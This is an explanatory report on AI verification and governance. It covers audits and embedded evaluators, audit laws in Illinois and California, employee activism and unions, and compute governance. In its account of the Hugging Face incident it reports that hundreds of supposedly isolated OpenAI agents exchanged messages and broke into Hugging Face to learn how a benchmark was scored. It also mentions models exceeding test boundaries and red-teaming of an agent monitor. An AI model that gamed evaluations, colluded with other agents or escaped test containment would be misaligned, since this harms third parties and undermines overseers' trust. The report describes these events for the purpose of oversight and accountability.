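| Incident sharing | Real failures that cast doubt on the tests | How many failures the developer kept quiet |

Privacy-preserving techniques are less relevant here, although encrypted computation might one day let auditors test a model without the developer exposing it. Even all ten mechanisms together would not prove that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A successful attack would reveal one, but attacks may fail only because the testers did not find the right approach.

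It matters which version of a model is tested. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. This is the right kind of detail to disclose, though the evidence for it is OpenAI's own answer.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, provided more information with its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed what OpenAI had given it, including the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It also disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. Readers can therefore be fairly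 sure that an outsider tested the model, but much less sure what the main measurement means.

### The follow-up in *Science*

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter article in *Science*, summarised and updated the proposals a year later. It dropped the three hardware mechanisms and regrouped the seven institutional and software ones by who does the work. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy techniques help developers improve their own practices. Audits, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders a reason to look for problems and a way to tell users what they find.

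The article distinguishes trust in a machine, which depends mostly on competence and reliability, from trust in people, which also depends on their motives. The proposed mechanisms mostly do not address motives. An audit might confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether its managers would ignore the results under commercial pressure.

Avin and colleagues also discussed competition law in the main text, whereas the 2020 report had covered it mainly in an appendix. Regulators may object when rival companies cooperate, even on safety, and using an independent auditor or red team avoids some of this problem. Avin and colleagues were firmer about audits than the 2020 report, arguing that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns, and that a developer that fails an audit must face meaningful consequences.

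Twitter had already offered bounties, in July 2021, to people who could find bias in the software that cropped its users' pictures. The European Commission had also proposed an AI law that included audit trails, incident sharing and third-party auditors. The authors presented their mechanisms as a way to make such regulation more effective, not as an alternative to it.

### Developers among the authors

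Many of the 2020 report's fifty-nine authors worked for companies that it proposed to check. Ten gave OpenAI as an affiliation, including two of the five lead authors, and a third lead author had done part of the work there. Five more were at Google and one was at Intel. Only three were at CSER or CFI. The report as a whole had no formal peer review, though outside reviewers commented on parts of it. The authors acknowledged that women, people of colour and people from poor communities had been under-represented at the workshop.

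A critic could see the companies' influence in how mild the recommendations are. Developers "should pilot" bounties and "should share more information" about incidents, and the recommendation on audits is only to set up a task force. None of the ten recommendations would give an outsider the power to stop a release. But people who build AI systems know which records exist and which tests are practical, and a report written without them might have recommended impossible things. The report also states that regulation "will be required" to make developers provide evidence for important claims, which suggests it was not meant as a defence of self-regulation.

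The authors' employers are a better reason to ask what the report left out than to doubt that a log or an audit would work, which anyone can judge independently.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York require frontier AI developers to disclose safety information but not to hire an auditor. The Illinois act, SB 315, requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to have an independent third party audit their compliance annually. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

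The act also makes one of the other proposals, incident sharing, at least partly compulsory. Developers must report significant safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They must also publish their safety practices, and employees get confidential channels for raising concerns. Nobody yet knows how well the audits will work, because they haven't started. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

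California's AB 1405, one of two bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. This resembles a licensing scheme that Brundage and colleagues discussed but thought might not be feasible, because AI systems and the methods for testing them vary so much.

The other bill, SB 813, sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on existing law and stricter standards based on the best current practice.

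Illinois requires audits, while California has a register of auditors and a voluntary assessment scheme. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits nationally. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists it as pending, with sponsors from both parties.

It is unclear whether the 2020 report influenced any of this. Morrison Foerster says the Illinois act was modelled largely on the earlier California and New York laws, and McNerney's office says the idea behind SB 813 came from a panel of experts appointed by the governor. The idea of outside audits is also much older than AI, as the 2020 report noted, citing finance and air travel.

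### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary promises have moved faster than the law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

On 29 September six companies, including both of these, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and does not specify a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026),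 in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells the accredited AI assurance that would fill the gap.

The evaluators' terms soon caused disputes. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

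Ten days later Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

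Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for the security company Suzu Labs, used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its regulator, Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to invite it again.

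In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assignment is unusually close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, because it starts from four explicit claims: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions on each claim, including what it could not assess.

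The conditions are restrictive, however. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not evidence that is merely unflattering, and Apollo is free to explain how any redaction or refusal limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

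Money is another threat to independence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, but the companies give it free access to their models. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will receive direct funding for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. The Illinois law does not entirely solve this problem, because the developer still hires its own auditor.

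Access also depends on staff being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. If other employees share that belief, they may say less to evaluators, whatever the contracts allow.

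A reviewer that depends on a developer for access can still reach an unfavourable verdict. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is one case, and a company with more to hide might not have asked for a review at all.

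### The Hugging Face incident

The dates of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, come from OpenAI's own technical report and news coverage of it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might not have heard about the attack so soon, or at all.

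Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated and published reports on 26 August. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. Tom's Guide describes the agents more generally as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

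The investigation shows why audit trails matter. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but its own records could hardly have shown how hundreds of agents had coordinated inside OpenAI's test environment. The investigation was also a form of incident sharing, although it named the companies and the 2020 authors had suggested anonymous reports. But it came six weeks after the attack. An investigation can establish what went wrong and help prevent a repeat, though it cannot show beforehand that a system is safe to run.

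The break-in happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully said that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, even though the test itself was the source of the harm. Testing by outsiders also carries this risk. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a test. Some of these evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so a full claim about testing should cover how the testers contained the model.

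Outside checking has since moved closer to prevention, by testing a safeguard before it fails. In October 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks attacking, or red teaming, the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and they found several new weaknesses, according to a list of updates from METR. A three-week test by two people cannot rule out other weaknesses, but OpenAI now has specific faults to fix, and a later team can check whether it has fixed them.

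### True claims that do not matter much

Brundage and colleagues recognised that a developer could satisfy every auditor and still be dangerous if the claims it chose to have checked were unimportant. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but the public usually cares more about the broad ones. For example, an auditor can confirm that a model refused 98% of a fixed list of harmful requests, but there is no comparable way to confirm that releasing the model will be good for society.

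*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes the related criticism that most methods of evaluating AI examine a model and its outputs in isolation, although people's trust depends on what happens once they use it. A medical chatbot might answer exam questions accurately and still give bad advice to a frightened patient who leaves out an important symptom. Compliance audits have a similar weakness, because a developer can comply fully with a law that requires the wrong things.

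The best reply is to choose better claims. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI are much broader than a score on a list of requests, and they concern one of the most serious dangers, that a model might secretly work against its developers. They will also be harder to settle. A single example would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion, but if Apollo finds none, the claim will remain only probable.

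Even an important finding may have little effect. The 2020 paper warned that people harmed by AI often lack the power to make a company change course after someone shows that its claims are false. Penalties could help, but those in Illinois are small for the companies they cover. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that amount, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The White House accord has no penalties. A signatory that released a model after a damning audit would embarrass itself and perhaps its board, but it would not break any of the accord's rules.

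## Protest and organising by AI researchers and engineers

Employees can put pressure on an AI company to avoid bad decisions, even where the law does not, by refusing to work on a project, threatening to leave, or telling the public what they know. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, then at CSER, asked why such pressure had sometimes worked and whether it would keep working. He used "activism" broadly, to include open letters, private talks with diplomats and the founding of research centres as well as strikes and boycotts. His "AI community" included researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, mostly in the United States and Europe.

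### The campaigns of 2013 to 2019

| Campaign | What the campaigners wanted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, from 2013 | An international ban on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves | Talks at the United Nations, but no ban |
| Safe and beneficial AI, from 2015 | More research on safety and ethics, and shared principles | New research centres, over a dozen sets of principles and a part in writing EU guidelines |
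| Boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, 2018 | No work on autonomous weapons with an arms company | A statement from KAIST that it would not work on them |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage | Google's decision not to renew the contract, and its first AI principles |
| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | An end to Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine | Nothing that Belfield records, though Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project |
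| Google walkout, 2018 | Action on sexual harassment | An end to contracts that kept full-time employees' complaints out of court |
| Immigration contracts, 2018 | An end to technology companies' work for US immigration and border agencies | No clear success |

Project Maven is the best-known case. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse. The employees changed what Google did, but the programme continued without the company, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says that American forces have reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

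Concessions that follow a protest may also have other causes, which Belfield does not try to rule out. He was also writing about his own community, and discloses that he was an associate fellow at CFI, one of the new centres on his list.

### Influence through expertise

An epistemic community is a network of experts with recognised knowledge of a subject who agree on what counts as evidence, share beliefs about causes and values, and want the same policy. One example is the scientists who turned American officials against missile defence. Officials who cannot judge a technical question themselves have to rely on someone, and they find it hard to ignore experts who agree.

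Belfield took five conditions for success from the political scientist Mai'a Cross and applied them to AI:

- The issue is prominent but poorly understood, so decision-makers need advice. AI met this condition, though he expected the novelty to fade.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them. AI researchers had access to both company heads and governments.
- The question suits technical evidence, and the experts' aims fit those of existing institutions. Researchers could measure bias in software, but they had no figures on the harm from autonomous weapons, because armies had not deployed them.
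- The experts get involved early, before officials have settled on a way of thinking about the problem. Belfield thought this opportunity was shrinking as AI became more political.
- The experts are credible and more united than their opponents. He thought this was true in 2020, but warned that people who favoured military work might become the more united side.

### Influence through scarcity

The second framework treats researchers as workers. An unhappy employee can leave ("exit") or stay and demand changes ("voice"), and managers listen more carefully to people they cannot afford to lose. Bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side for refusing a deal while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield again used five conditions, this time from the labour scholars Kenneth Dau-Schmidt and Benjamin Ellis:

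- **The product.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a strike would hurt quickly. Companies that sell to the public also fear bad publicity more than a company like Palantir, which relies on large clients.
- **The structure of bargaining.** This was the one condition Belfield judged unfavourable. Few technology workers had unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Friendlier union laws or legal help could improve their position.
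- **The way the work is done.** AI companies needed highly skilled people and could not run on a skeleton crew. A shift from research to routine implementation would weaken the workers.
- **The labour market.** Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that demand exceeded supply. More graduates would reduce their power unless demand grew as fast.
- **Commitment to acting together.** In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield worried that a larger workforce would be less close-knit, though ethics courses might make new recruits more willing to act.

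In an appendix he added that employees might be "veto players" on military AI, meaning that companies and governments could not expand it without the employees' agreement.

Belfield scored all these conditions by his own judgement and did not say how much each one matters. The frameworks are therefore better at explaining a result afterwards than at predicting one. They are still useful for later cases, because a group often has one of the two kinds of influence without the other.

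### OpenAI in 2023 and the right to warn

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

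The OpenAI employees relied almost entirely on bargaining power, which scarce workers can use as easily to protect a chief executive as to restrain one. OpenAI could not replace its whole staff, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made it easy for them to leave. Their expertise mattered little, since their case did not depend on any technical finding. They also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

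In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that insiders knew about dangers the public could not see. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. The signatories had expertise, but most had already left their companies and six withheld their names, so they could hardly threaten a strike.

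Their demands addressed the weakness Belfield had identified in non-disclosure agreements, and companies have met them only in part. OpenAI had already released former staff from non-disparagement terms the month before, after press reports. Google DeepMind still had British contracts in 2026 that banned criticism for life. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, Google dropped the post-employment ban for new staff after employees objected. An executive said internally that Google would not enforce the ban against people who left, but existing contracts stayed the same.

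In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been pressing for limits on models that conceal more of their reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by *Hindustan Times*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher and examined their phones. The three deny sharing any secrets. Whether or not they did, their scarce skills did not protect them as individuals from dismissal.

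### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces the pledge to the outcry over Project Maven. Google deleted the list in February 2025, Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

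The employees' victory lasted less than seven years, and the company did not need their consent to reverse it, which counts against the idea that staff hold a veto. Two Google employees had warned during the Dragonfly protest that opposing one dubious project after another could not be the only safeguard.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. More than 600 employees opposed the deal, Computer Weekly reports, far fewer than had signed the Maven letter. Earlier that year, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the agreements allow "any lawful use" and reportedly give the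 companies no right to veto the government's decisions.

Several of Belfield's conditions had worsened by then. Military AI was no longer a new question, and supporters of military work had gained ground, as he had feared. Protest had also become riskier. Google dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Threatening to leave also gives employees less leverage when rivals do the same work. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic.

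DeepMind's London staff responded by trying to form a union, which would improve the condition that Belfield rated worst. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. In spring 2026, 98% of voters backed the attempt in a ballot open only to DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union. In November that union and another, Unite, asked a government committee to trigger a formal ballot covering about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in *WIRED*.

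British law now makes such efforts somewhat easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) describes a new right for unions to enter workplaces. But Semafor notes that the law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind's managers argue that staff can negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. A personal right to refuse certain work looks easier to present as a working condition than a ban on military customers.

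Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, concluded that petitions were not enough and that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

### A protest that the employers supported

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest recent letter, staff at the leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." such research, so that it could be slowed down later. They did not call for a slowdown now or ask anything of their employers.

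A letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures from AI staff on 28 July, the day it launched (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic endorsed the letter outright. OpenAI said that progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help develop the tools to do so.

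The open letter by frontier lab employees shows little about their bargaining power, because they threatened nothing and the companies conceded nothing. Signatures are also harder to interpret when the boss has signed too than they were on the Maven letter, where signing meant opposing management. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a rough count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic may attract people who worry more about AI, or its staff may have found it easier to sign something their chief executive had signed. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, and they rely on LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company.

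The letter is better evidence of expert opinion. Senior researchers at competing companies agreed publicly that they might lose control of the technology. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps make it "common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. But their agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites a Google signatory who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

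A company can also agree sincerely and still not slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. If that is right, employees and managers have good reason to lobby the government together, but the government has to be willing to act. Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026) reports that after Amodei argued for pacing in September, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX". Trump also said that slowing down would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

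Wright adds that both companies have continued to train more powerful systems, despite some limits on releases. By November there was disagreement inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, some of whom wanted their companies to stop training new models. Staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are. But stopping training would be a major concession, so an employer's response to that demand would reveal much more about the employees' power than the July letter did.

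### Are AI researchers still hard to replace?

Belfield's argument about scarcity rests on conditions that have changed since 2020. Most obviously, AI now does much of the work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is self-reported, and someone still has to choose the experiments and judge the results. But the workers Belfield described were powerful partly because a company could not keep operating with only a few staff. If a few managers could keep hundreds of coding agents running during a strike, the strike would hurt the company much less.

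For now, the people who direct this work may be more valuable than ever. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* claims that good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave. It also warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year. DeepMind staff gave Steinhorn the same reason for organising now. These sources all want workers to organise, so they have a reason to stress both the workers' power and the deadline, but the two claims are consistent.

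Paying staff in shares can make protest easier or harder. In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim (2026) says many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are about to become extremely rich. An employee with $20 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, but one whose $20 million is still in company shares would lose money if a protest delayed the next model. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 should make it easier for staff to turn shares into cash, but it also gives them a daily share price to worry about. Steinhorn says stock options and high pay are among the reasons unions are rare in technology. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries.

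Layoffs give workers more reason to organise but also make them easier to threaten. She reports that staff at Meta, Google and Microsoft have become more interested in unions amid job losses, and that DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years because it fears losing talent. In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees complained that their company was investing in a future where it would be "easier to discard us". An Amazon programmer and a leading DeepMind researcher have very different bargaining positions.

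The size of the labour pool also depends on the distinction between ordinary engineering and frontier research. Belfield cited estimates from 2017 to 2019 that ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, a gap so wide that it must reflect different definitions. The larger figure is relevant to ordinary engineering jobs. The pool for research on frontier models is probably much smaller, and its members hold most of the bargaining power. Their signatures on a petition may therefore matter more than thousands of others, provided that they are willing to leave their jobs.

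### Who gave them the right?

A critic could object that these people have no democratic mandate, are far richer than most of the public, and may hold unusual views. Google staff who opposed Project Maven were resisting an elected government's programme, which many Americans may have supported. Belfield partly concedes the point by describing activists as promoting effects that are positive "in their view". The OpenAI revolt strengthens the objection, because the board had a formal duty to a mission of benefiting humanity, and employees with a large financial interest forced it to reverse its decision.

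One reply is that executives and shareholders have no public mandate either, so silencing staff would leave decisions to a smaller and richer group. Employees also see problems before outsiders do. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak.

This reply works well for disclosure and personal refusal. An engineer who tells a regulator about a danger leaves the decision to the regulator, and one who declines to build weapons does not stop the government from hiring someone else. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asked a government to act. The reply works less well when employees want to set policy themselves. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly threaten to strike if either company builds a particularly opaque kind of model, and in an extreme case force the beginnings of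 a pause on both. The public might welcome the result but would have had no more say in it than in the companies' present plans.

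## Computing power as a point of control

AI researchers can influence their employers because they are hard to replace. AI chips are also hard to replace, and they are far easier for a government to count, track and withhold than people are. Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means influencing AI by monitoring compute or controlling who gets it.

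*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case at length. Of its three corresponding authors, Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI, Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Haydn Belfield at CFI. Shahar Avin of CSER also contributed. Five of the nineteen authors were at OpenAI, which would have to obey many of the rules they discussed. The authors disagreed about which policies were desirable, so the paper offers options rather than recommending a single programme.

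Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. From about 2010 to 2023, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, growing about 350-million-fold in total. The amount of compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more, so most of the increase came from buying more chips and connecting them in larger clusters. Scaling laws gave companies a reason to keep spending. They describe an observed pattern: a model's average error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. They do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

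Governments usually regulate how people sell and use a product, not how companies develop it. Sastry and colleagues expected rules on the use of AI as well, but thought such rules could not prevent the worst harms. Someone who steals a model can run copies on a few chips without a regulator noticing. A single use may also cause a disaster, for example if a model designs a new pathogen and the design spreads online. And a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

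### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Large-scale training is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and they need permits and a power supply. A determined government could still hide a data centre underground. Satellite images cannot show whether the computers inside a data centre are training an AI model or doing something else.

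Compute is also excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. Only one project can use a given amount of processing power at a time. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Trained models can also be copied, and a stolen copy works as well as the original.

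The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic. An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assumed that a real training run would achieve 30% of that. At that rate, 20,000 of them would take about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knows how many chips of each type a building holds can therefore estimate the largest training run its owner could complete there in a year. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for talent, because citation counts are a poor predictor of who will invent the next important algorithm.

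Very few companies make the most advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A new competitor would need many years and billions of dollars to catch up, so a handful of governments can affect the global supply.

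This concentration also gives a few companies power over prices and access. In *Compute and Antitrust*, an article for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Belfield and Hua (2022) argued that competition authorities had neglected compute. They thought compute would suit these authorities well because it is easier to measure than talent or data. Remedies are also easier, because a regulator can make a company sell a data centre or share access to it, whereas employees transferred to a rival can resign.

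They saw a role for all four main branches of competition law. Authorities could examine mergers between chip companies. They could ask whether a dominant cloud provider rewards customers for buying only from it, or favours its own services. Agreements between chipmakers on security features may be harmless, but badly designed ones could shut out newcomers. The fourth branch, state aid law, is relevant because the European Chips Act lets governments cover the funding gap for a new chip factory.

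Competition policy and compute governance can conflict. If the authorities helped ten companies make the most advanced chips, prices might fall, but anyone trying to track the chips would have to watch ten supply chains. Belfield's later proposals depend on the same concentration that he and Hua presented as a problem.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues identified three uses for compute governance. The first is visibility, which means finding out who is developing advanced AI and how. Most developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, and outside China most of the data centres suitable for training large models belong to a few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments could require these companies to check and report the identity of any customer who rents a very large amount of compute, much as banks check their customers. Providers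 already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included a version of this policy for foreign customers and required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. One disadvantage of such reporting is that a regulator's files on every leading developer would attract spies.

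Allocation means changing who gets compute and how much. A modest example is giving academics more computing power, as Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020. A far more ambitious one is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices and release them gradually. The reserve's managers would review the evidence on safety at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. If they thought AI was advancing too fast, they might release half the chips that companies had ordered and keep the rest for graphics or less risky AI projects.

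Oil reserves and central banks are precedents for managing supply this way, but a compute reserve would be expensive, and its chips would lose value as better ones appeared. It would probably raise prices for everyone else. It would also give officials the rare power to set the pace of an entire technical field.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. One way to prevent them is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in constant communication. A manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed within an approved group but slowly with any chip outside it. A hospital could then use a small group for medical research, but nobody could combine many groups into a cluster suitable for frontier training. This would be more selective than refusing to sell the hospital any chips.

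The more drastic options include chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, and a switch that prevents large training runs from starting until several parties approve, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues describe these options as highly speculative, and warn that a hacker could exploit any mechanism that lets a regulator disable chips remotely.

### What compute governance cannot reach

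The authors list many dangers in governing compute. Almost everyone uses computers, so monitoring could expose private lives and trade secrets. Controls could slow economic growth, and a government with power over compute could use it against its opponents. Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computing. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford.

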